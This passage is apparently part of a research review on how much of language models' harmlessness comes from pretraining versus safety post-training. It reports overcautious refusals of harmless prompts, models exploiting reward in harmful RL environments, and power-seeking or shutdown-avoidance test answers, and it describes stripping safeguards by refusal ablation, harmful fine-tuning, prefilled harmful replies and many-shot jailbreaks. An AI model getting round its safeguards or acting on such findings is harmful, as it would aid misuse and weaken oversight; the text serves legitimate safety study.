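The previous section suggested that a base model may refuse because it is predicting what an assistant would say. If so, it should also represent what sort of character is speaking. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three chat models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Their "Assistant Axis" is the average for the model's normal replies minus the average over all roles. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant's end, while bards and ghosts lie far from it.

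To find out what the axis represented before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models. They had the models complete sentences that didn't indicate who was speaking, such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues infer that much of the Assistant persona, the character whose replies a chat model produces, comes from human characters in pretraining text, and that other associations, such as being an AI, are added later.

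Both base models came out after ChatGPT, so chatbot text may have contributed to these characters. The test also measured how speakers describe themselves, not whether they would help with a crime. The link to harm is more direct in chat models. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign the model a harmful role, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Moving activations towards the Assistant's end lowered the rate significantly, mostly without more refusals. For instance, when asked in the role of an eco-extremist how to disrupt a polluting business, Llama 3.3 suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. If the base model supplies part of the Assistant character, it may supply some harmlessness that a count of refusals misses.

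Pretraining also produces representations of harmful character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters, using 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They described a character called Alex in two contrasting ways, for example as malicious or as harmless, and had the model write what Alex would do. They then subtracted the average activations for one description from those for the other. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, which they attribute to how common and simple such behaviour is online. The humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

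These early directions still worked in the finished chat model, where adding the evil direction made the replies more evil. Yet the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their versions at the end of pretraining. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that two directions have different functions, which is another reason to interpret the 0.155 for refusal cautiously.

Later research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, also suggests that persona features exist before the fine-tuning. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracts these features from a chat model and leaves open whether they come from pretraining.

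### New features may be harder to find

Marks and colleagues caution that a "streetlight effect" may bias the evidence that chat models reuse representations from pretraining. Those representations may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers would find mostly reused representations, whatever the true proportion.

Several of the experiments above are open to this criticism. Arditi et al. and Lu et al. each chose one direction in a chat model and checked whether it had a meaning in the base model. A positive result shows that pretraining supplied something like that direction, but it doesn't rule out other machinery that post-training may have added, which neither group looked for.

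The objection barely weakens the claim that base models represent harm, because a positive result in a base model is enough to support it. It is a bigger problem for claims about proportions, such as that post-training "mostly" reuses existing features. Interpretability methods can also detect new features, as Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of refusal directions suggests. Marks and colleagues cite studies that split activations into many separate features and found some that only post-trained models have. In one of those studies, these features made up less than 1% of the total.

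A few new features can have a large effect on behaviour, so that percentage doesn't measure how much post-training matters. The new features often relate to behaviours specific to chat models, including refusal. In the chat models Arditi and colleagues studied, manipulating a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions was enough to switch refusals on or off.

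## What safety post-training adds

In 2023, researchers could cheaply turn a base model such as Meta's LLaMA into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The model learned to follow instructions but learned very little about which ones to decline. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave such a model malicious instructions, read its first 50 replies and judged 44 unsafe.

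They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of them refusals, to a training set of 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Harmfulness, as scored by another model, started to fall with only 100 of these safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Safety examples made a large difference even when they were only about 3% of the data. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and results were similar for a larger LLaMA and another model, Falcon.

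This result supports both sides of the argument about where harmlessness comes from. LLaMA's pretraining data included a great deal of text in which people condemn burglary and fraud, yet after Alpaca training the model helped with both, so learning those norms in pretraining was not enough to make it refuse. But a few hundred safety examples are far too few to teach a model what burglary is, why people object to it, and what else they object to for similar reasons, so the model must have learned most of that already.

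Another test by Bianchi and colleagues shows that a model can recognize a norm without acting on it. They rewrote instructions to argue for hateful or controversial claims as questions about whether the model agreed. Even the model without safety data answered these questions safely, for example by rejecting a claim that blamed migrants for violence against women, but it wrote an argument for the same kind of claim when told to.

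### What the safety examples were competing with

Helpfulness training may have caused part of the problem that the safety examples fixed. Before any post-training, the LLaMA base model refused about half of the harmful requests in the test described earlier. After Alpaca training, 44 of 50 replies were unsafe. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. But 20,000 examples of following instructions could plausibly weaken a model's tendency to refuse. If so, the safety examples partly restore that tendency, and comparison with a helpful-only model makes safety post-training look more effective than comparison with the base model would.

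Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which had already been through OpenAI's safety post-training, to write the safe replies in the training examples, and then checked them by hand. LLaMA needed little training on these replies to adopt their policy on what to refuse, but developing that policy had already taken a lot of work.

Guanaco, a related model, was not deliberately trained on safety data, yet only 24 of its 50 replies were unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues infer that its training conversations included some refusals. But Guanaco's standard prompt describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", and a similar introduction raised the refusal rate of the older base model Pythia from 13% to 100%. Either the refusals in the training data or the prompt could explain the difference.

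Models trained on a small safety set also learned something cruder than a rule against helping with harm. A model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of such prompts being answered normally. Models whose safety training used harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models whose safety training used instructions.

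### The first few words

Qi and colleagues measured where in a reply safety training changes a model's predictions. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and at each position k in the answer compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of its base model:

divergence at position k = Σ P_chat(token) × log [P_chat(token) / P_base(token)]

The divergence is summed over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the base and chat models make identical predictions and grows as they disagree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Consistent with this, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the reply was started with longer portions of a harmful answer.

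Starting a base model's reply with a refusal can also make the model look about as safe as a chat model. About 96% of the Llama 2 chat model's replies to harmful requests opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the Gemma base model's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. This works because base models learn in pretraining how a text that begins with a refusal usually continues.

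Post-training adds more than the five-word apology. The requests in this test were all harmful, and the earlier results from Olmo 3 show that a supplied apology makes a base model refuse most safe requests too. Choosing when to apologise is harder, and the chat models did it reliably.

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on early tokens to the training data. In SFT, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't naturally start helping with a burglary and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests start with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training does little to change how it would continue from there.

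If this is right, different training should affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression in three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallowness therefore seems to result from common training methods rather than from a limit on what post-training can do.

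Models also seem to recognise harm partway through writing a harmful reply, even when they continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a signal of harmfulness in the activations that becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. The signal is strong only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn there, and it is much weaker in the reply's own tokens. Ordinary safety training evidently connects recognising harm to refusing at the start of the turn, but much less so later in the reply.

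### Reasons without refusals

If so much depends on an opening phrase, a model that never trained on such phrases might be less safe. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this on four base models in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each reply in 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into a statement that declines the request and a rationale that explains what is wrong with it. They then trained separate versions of each model on the statements, the rationales or both, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

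A model trained only on rationales answers a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, without apologising or saying that it can't help. The table shows the share of requests that two of the models complied with, as judged by a larger model. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound harmful, so a higher share is better on those two.

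| Base model | Safety replies contain | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and rationale | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Rationale only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

Dropping the statement lowered safety by up to six percentage points on direct requests but did not lower average safety across four sets of jailbreak prompts. The models also answered far more of the harmless requests. Rationales that named the particular act worked even better, raising Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe to 80%.

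Refusal phrases are one fairly blunt way to make a model harmless. They also reduce compliance with safe requests for a reason unrelated to their meaning. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's compliance on XSTest-Safe dropped from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with refusals. When all the safety replies start identically, the model apparently learns to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains words like "kill" or "blow up", and then continues with a cautionary reply.

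Kim and Kim also got similar behaviour from the base models without any fine-tuning. They put five example conversations in the prompt, two of them about safety, and let the base model answer the next request. With rationales in the two safety examples, Llama complied with 6% of the requests in each harmful set and with 81% and 84% of those in the two harmless sets. No parameters changed, so the base model could already tell these requests apart and respond suitably, given these examples. This ability is therefore very unlikely to come from fine-tuning on 256 examples, though Llama 3.1, released in 2024, may have learned some of it from chatbot text on the web.

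### Reweighting what the model already does

There is a mathematical reason why a little training can go a long way. Many post-training methods maximise a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, build on a known solution to this problem:

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward. For a choice between refusing and complying, this means

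new odds of refusing = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the factor is 20. If a model used to refuse half the time, its odds of refusing rise from 1:1 to 20:1, so it now refuses about 95% of the time. A model that used to refuse once in 10,000 times now refuses about once in 500. The same training makes an existing tendency almost certain but leaves a very rare behaviour rare. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. It also doesn't prove that the result comes from pretraining, since a large enough reward can make almost any reply dominant.

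DPO comes from the same formula, and its results depend heavily on the starting model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO to a small Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 unseen harmful requests. These metrics measure whether the preferred reply has become more likely relative to the rejected one. A refusal can become a hundred times more likely and still be too unlikely to appear. The paper attributes the failures to the model's strong tendency to comply and a small dataset. It then uses SFT on safety examples, which directly raises the probability of refusals.

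DPO can even make a model less safe. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the post-training data released with Olmo 3. They first used the model's internal features to look for concepts that distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones, and found pairs in which the preferred reply complies with an unsafe request. As they predicted, the model scored lower on safety after DPO than after SFT. In one example, the SFT model refuses and redirects the user, while the DPO model adds disclaimers and follows the request more closely.

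The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model also fell by about three points at this stage, but that decline is harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues average the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts with its score on a social bias test and its error rate on questions about dangerous knowledge, so a model can lose points by answering more of those questions correctly.

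### The coin flip in detail

Nguyen's coin-flip test, introduced earlier, measures a preference instead of a refusal, and DPO seems to have the opposite effect in this test. Marks and colleagues devised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The text stops in the middle of the user's message, so the model predicts the user's next word.

In one of their items, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. To score an item, one ignores all other continuations:

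P(harmless) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 0.989

bias = P(harmless) − P(harmful) ≈ 0.989 − 0.011 = 0.978

A model that treats the coin as fair scores 0, and one that always predicts the harmless task scores 1.

A single item is weak evidence, because a model may favour the word "heads" or whichever task comes first. Nguyen therefore paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote each of the 100 pairs in four versions, making 400 items. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one pair. The hypothetical model has a slight tendency to choose heads, a slighter one to choose the first task, and a stronger one to choose the harmless task.

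| First task | Harmless task if | P(heads) | P(harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Heads | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | Tails | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Harmful | Heads | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmful | Tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column averages 0.65, so the bias is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The preferences for heads and for the first task don't affect the average, because each raises two of the rows and lowers the other two by the same amount.

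Among the base models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, only the largest Qwen scored noticeably above zero. In the post-trained versions, scores generally rose with model size. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.58, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08. One small Gemma model scored slightly below zero.

The lean also correlates with the models' stated preferences. Nguyen asked six of the post-trained models which task in each pair they would rather do. They chose the harmless one every time, but with varying confidence. The harmful tasks that a model rejected most confidently tended to produce the largest lean in its coin flips, with a correlation of 0.62 across all six models.

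### Where the lean appears in training

As a base model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct had a bias of 0.10 toward the harmless outcome (a 55% probability). The bias stayed about the same through SFT, then rose to 0.40 (70%) at DPO. The final reinforcement learning stage left the bias unchanged, but increased it further when the prompt used the model's chat formatting. Olmo 3 32B Think stayed near the base model's value at every stage.

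As noted earlier, Nguyen attributes the difference to the data used in DPO. But Bhalla and colleagues found that preference pairs from the Dolci collection weakened refusals in Llama. If the same happens in Olmo, a single training stage can strengthen a model's preference for harmless tasks while making it easier to talk into harmful ones. This is only a possibility, because no one has measured both effects in the same model with the same data, but it fits the idea that refusing harmful tasks and preferring harmless ones are separate parts of harmlessness.

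The base model is also less neutral internally than in its output. Nguyen used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the activations at earlier layers. About nine-tenths of the way through the Olmo base model, the bias reached 0.31, and the last layers then cancelled most of it. SFT removed this internal bias. DPO brought it back at about twice the size, and much of it remained in the output.

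DPO adds the lean toward the harmless outcome to the model's output, but something learned before post-training already favoured that outcome inside the network. This may have come from ordinary text, in which people ask for help with dice more often than with mass poisoning, or from the instruction data in Olmo's midtraining. The logit lens is also an imperfect way to measure this, because it uses the network's final step to decode earlier layers, which that step wasn't built to do.

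### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues propose a general account of post-training, the persona selection model. A language model learns in pretraining to write many kinds of characters, and post-training then "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot's user is mainly dealing with that character, roughly as a reader deals with a character in a novel. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is new, and they allow that the Assistant can learn new skills in post-training.

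On this account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant declines to explain how to break into a house, characters who would decline become more likely than characters who would help. This would explain why Bianchi and colleagues needed so few examples, since the examples only had to pick out a law-abiding character that LLaMA had already learned from text. It may also explain why rationales work without refusals, since someone who explains what is wrong with arson probably won't help with it. The Assistant Axis made base models write as more helpful and professional people, which is also consistent with this account.

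Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that the Assistant character explains most of a chatbot's conduct. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to fit the training data than building a new kind of agent. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but in another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

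Some of the results above fit the account poorly. Training on questions carried over only partly to instructions, though a person who won't answer a question about burglary won't write a guide to it either. And a character who says "Thank you for asking!" has no obvious reason to be more suspicious of harmless requests. Both results look more like associations between particular wordings and particular replies.

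The account is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. If the few hundred safety examples had made no difference, its supporters could have said that the 20,000 obedient replies were stronger evidence about the Assistant's character. Predictions made before an experiment would test the account better.

### A preference in the character or in the predictor

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own, so all the preferences belong to the Assistant. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims the Assistant doesn't share. In between, a simple "router" that developed in post-training selects which character appears, and its selections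 may serve a goal that none of the characters has.

Outside a chat, a post-trained model mostly still continues text like a predictor, except when the text is extremely harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued with code. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the first lines of a document on producing a biological weapon, also without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. A network that only predicted text would have continued the document. On a relaxed version of the operating-system view, post-training has added something like a content filter, a new mechanism without goals.

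The coin flip is a similar case. Standard post-training trains a model only on the assistant's words, and here the next word is the user's. If the Assistant were just a character with its own lines, its preferences shouldn't affect the model's prediction of a result that the user reports. Learning about users from safety data, an alternative explanation Nguyen considers, should make the model expect the harmful task more often, because that data contains many harmful requests from users.

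Nguyen offers two explanations. In the first, the Assistant is still one character on top of a neutral predictor, but its traits affect how the model writes other speakers, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". In the second, post-training has built the preference into the predictor itself, so the predictor is no longer separate from the character, and the model as a whole favours outcomes in which nobody asks for nerve gas, whoever is speaking.

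The test measures only the lean on the user's turn, which could come from a trait that leaks from a character or from a bias in the predictor. Finding the lean in the last layers of the network doesn't distinguish these explanations, because either a leaked trait or a predictor bias could be in those layers. Either could also be easy to change, so it doesn't help to know that the lean can shrink or reverse after narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice, of the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

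If the preference belongs to the Assistant, much of it came from pretraining, and it should change when a different character takes over. If it belongs to the predictor, post-training has added something that pretraining never had, and the preference might persist across characters. Nguyen suggests testing this by training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the preference changes with the character.

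Even that might not show which explanation is right. Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant's traits could carry over into every character a model writes, which would be very hard to tell apart from a biased predictor. Anyone testing the first explanation against the second therefore has to say in advance how far they expect the traits to carry over.

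## How model size changes the comparison

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones. They learn more from it about which acts people condemn, but they also get better at imitating threats and instructions for fraud. Larger base models should therefore be safer than smaller ones before any safety training only if learning what people condemn also makes a model less likely to write harmful text by default.

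### Toxic text from larger base models

Early tests of the effect of model size measured toxicity. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a series of base models from DeepMind with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models about 10,000 sentence beginnings from the web and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Larger models matched the tone of the beginnings more closely, so they wrote more toxic continuations after toxic beginnings, though the trend levelled off near 7 billion parameters. With no beginning to continue, toxicity was low and did not rise with size.

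The larger models produced more toxic continuations of toxic text, but they were also better at recognising toxicity. After seeing 20 labelled examples, the largest model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, while the smaller models did no better than chance.

When the prompt described Gopher as a respectful, polite and inclusive conversation partner, toxicity no longer rose with model size. It mostly fell slightly, perhaps because larger models follow such a description more closely. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists a similar result for truthfulness. The largest pretrained models were the least truthful on one test, but larger models were more accurate when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This responsiveness to prompts can also reduce safety. According to the same paper, "many-shot" jailbreaks, which fill the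 prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, need fewer examples to work on larger models.

Other early reports disagreed about whether larger models are more toxic, possibly because they compared models trained on different text. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, found almost no relationship between size and toxicity across base models from different families (a correlation of 0.015). Among the Pythia models, which all have the same pretraining data, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic language is a rare pattern that only larger models learn well. Their prompts came in equal numbers from four levels of toxicity, so the rise may partly come from larger models matching the tone of their prompts, as seen in Gopher.

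Some small models also score well on toxicity because they write so little. The smallest model in a multilingual comparison had the lowest toxicity, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5.

### Human attacks on three sizes of model

In toxicity tests, nobody asks the model for help with anything. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers hold conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. They collected 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

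- **Plain:** a base model with one example conversation in its prompt, so that it replies as an assistant.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model writes 16 replies, and a preference model (a network trained on people's choices between two replies) picks out the two least harmful.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the prompted model after training to earn high scores from the preference model.

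Ganguli and colleagues had attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4 and had the preference model score every reply, using the worst score for the whole conversation. By the preference model's scores, the reinforcement learning version became harder to attack as it grew, and the other three showed no trend. The rejection sampling version was the hardest to attack overall, apparently because its replies were evasive. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

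The plain models don't support the prediction, since a nearly twentyfold increase in size made them neither safer nor more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised that harmfulness didn't increase, because their earlier work had found more toxicity in larger models. The flat trend could still result from two changes that cancel out, such as better judgement about what to refuse and more competent answers when the model does help.

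The reinforcement learning models' improvement with size may not mean that they became more harmless. Training rewarded them for scoring well on the same preference model that was later used to measure their harmlessness, so larger models may simply have become better at getting high scores from it. The attackers' ratings avoid this problem but are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

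The preference model also grew with the assistant it trained, from a small one for the smallest assistant to a 52-billion-parameter one for the 52-billion-parameter assistant. A better preference model could therefore explain some of the improvement. Differences between the attackers probably don't explain it, because the trends remained after statistical controls for each attacker's skill and for how harmful the attack was meant to be.

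### The coin flip at different sizes

The coin-flip test separates base and post-trained models more clearly. Nguyen found little or no lean towards harmless tasks in base models, even at 72 billion parameters, but post-trained models do lean that way, and the lean generally grows with size.

The growth is not perfectly steady. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 models scored 0.24 at 7 billion parameters and 0.66 at 14 billion, but 0.58 at 32 billion. Gemma 3 rose from slightly below zero at 4 billion to 0.26 at 12 billion and 0.58 at 27 billion. Qwen has the largest lean after post-training and the only base model with a noticeable lean, so its pretraining data may contribute.

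The base model scores are only weak evidence that larger base models haven't absorbed more human norms. A model that predicts text well should give both sides of a fair coin equal odds, and so score close to zero, however much it knows about right and wrong. The scores do suggest that larger base models don't prefer harmless tasks strongly enough to distort their predictions, whereas larger post-trained models often do.

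Larger models may also keep more of the lean after harmful fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice erased or reversed it in Llama 3.1 8B, removed most of it in Qwen 2.5 14B, and reduced it modestly in Qwen 2.5 32B. But the Llama model's lean was only 0.08 before fine-tuning, and three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

### Dangerous knowledge and willingness to share it

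A larger model that agrees to a harmful request can give more useful help. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and knowledge in one measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × compliance with dangerous requests

The researchers measure accuracy with a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, and the researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, so a model that would otherwise refuse still gets a score. They measure compliance with a separate set of openly harmful requests, and an automated judge decides whether the model helped. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

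Dombrowski and colleagues tested post-trained Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by refusal ablation. The table gives their biology results, and its last three columns are calculated from their published rates. A dash means they have no result for that combination.

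| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Capability, original | Capability, harmful fine-tuning | Capability, refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |
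| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

With safeguards, Llama's effective dangerous capability stays at or below 0.03 at every size except 70 billion parameters. Without safeguards, it roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy in most models, so the safeguards had suppressed the models' knowledge without removing it.

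Dombrowski and colleagues describe effective dangerous capability with safeguards as roughly constant, because refusal and capability both improve with size. That doesn't quite fit either family. Compliance is close to zero even in the smallest Llama model, so refusal has little room to improve. In Qwen, compliance falls from 74% to 21% as size increases, and effective dangerous capability falls by about half. The safety gap widens with size in both families, but in Qwen this is partly because the smallest models had weak safeguards to begin with.

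Greater knowledge explains only about half of the increase in Llama after refusal ablation. From 1 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rises from 56% to 82% and compliance from 67% to 99%, each by a factor of about 1.5. Ablation may work less well on small models, or the judge may give them less credit because their answers are poor. Either way, the larger models show no sign that pretraining gave them a stronger tendency to refuse that survives ablation. However, ablation may also remove refusal learned in pretraining, since removing the refusal direction stopped two of the base models discussed earlier from refusing.

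The absolute numbers are less informative than the trends. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25 by guessing among four options. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model could answer the harmful requests as well as it answers the harmless test questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger.

### What else changes with size

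Most studies of model size compare finished chat models, and developers may have trained the larger ones differently. In *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, larger models gave harmful answers less often. The study notes that this could be because organisations able to train very large models can also afford more safety work. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a moderate negative correlation (−0.36) between size and violations among 46 open-weight models. But Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters, and the study concludes that training data and alignment methods probably matter more than size.

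Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but post-training can still vary. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of Dombrowski and colleagues' biology requests, and the newer Llama 3.3 70B complied with 18%. The gap between these two models of the same size is far larger than the gap between Llama's smallest and largest models.

Larger models in a family can also be less safe. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe replies from post-trained Gemma 3 models was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. In Nguyen's test, the same models' preference for harmless tasks grew between 4 and 27 billion parameters. The test sets differ, but the contrast is further evidence that a model can prefer harmless tasks more strongly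 without refusing harmful requests more often.

Whether larger models behave more or less harmfully can depend on the task, even within the same set of models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models with reinforcement learning in environments where harmful behaviour could earn reward. Larger models exploited that opportunity less in a simulated therapy setting (correlation with size of −0.84), but more in settings involving advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

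Model size can also affect how accurately harmlessness is measured. Canale points out that the same attacker or judge may catch a smaller fraction of failures as models get stronger, which would make large models look safer than they are.

### One recipe at every size

Canale also ran a more controlled experiment, giving Qwen 2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same corrective training and measuring how much each needed to reach a fixed target. One target was to choose the risky answer at most 5% of the time on questions about seeking power, gaining wealth, avoiding shutdown and accepting correction. Canale fitted the results to a power law:

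training compute needed ∝ N^α

Here N is the number of parameters. The compute per example is proportional to N, so the number of examples needed scales as N^(α − 1). For the risky answers, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many examples. For truthfulness, α was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed about 9% as many. The result for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user states) was too uncertain to classify.

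This fits the coin-flip scores, where post-training seems to affect larger models more. Larger base models may already represent the relevant distinctions better and so need fewer examples to act on them. They may also start closer to the target. The truthfulness trend became much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error rate.

The experiment measured models' answers to two-choice questions about power and did not test whether they refuse harmful requests. The advantage of size also shrank among the largest models, so the fitted line may not hold for frontier systems. The corrective training was the same for every model, but Qwen 2.5's pretraining settings and architecture vary with size.

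Pythia models of different sizes share the same pretraining data. Canale reanalysed an existing experiment in which researchers trained these models as classifiers, for example to detect spam, and then trained them to resist adversarial inputs. Larger models again needed fewer examples, with a model ten times larger needing about 38% as many. But smaller models went through more rounds of the later training, and resisting attacks on a spam filter is only distantly related to refusing to help a scammer.

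Neither experiment varied the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues did, but only in models of one size, and they say it is still unknown how the effect changes with scale.

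## What remains when safety training is removed or overwritten

Refusal ablation or a small amount of fine-tuning makes ordinary chat models comply with most harmful requests and leaves their abilities largely intact. This happened with most of the Llama and Qwen models tested with the Safety Gap Toolkit.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does much less damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of everyday instructions. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, so both models still avoided giving a harmful answer about nine times in ten.

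Safety training is easy to remove deliberately, and the model that remains complies with nearly everything. Many people conclude that pretraining contributed nothing to harmlessness, but this assumes that removal takes away only the safety training.

### Why removal is not subtraction

By the definition of a stage's effect given earlier, the effect of safety training is the difference in some measure of behaviour, γ, between the finished model and one that never had that training. A removal experiment makes a different comparison:

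effect of removal = γ(chat model) − γ(chat model after removal)

The two effects can differ a lot. Suppose that ablation lowers a chat model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to nearly zero. Measured by removal, safety training accounts for nearly 90 percentage points of the refusal rate. But if the base model already refused 48% of these requests, the average for the three base models described earlier, all of post-training added only 42 points.

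One reason for the discrepancy is that ablation also disables refusal mechanisms that a model had before post-training, as it did in the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. In model families like these, ablating the chat model probably removes the base model's refusals as well as the ones that developers added.

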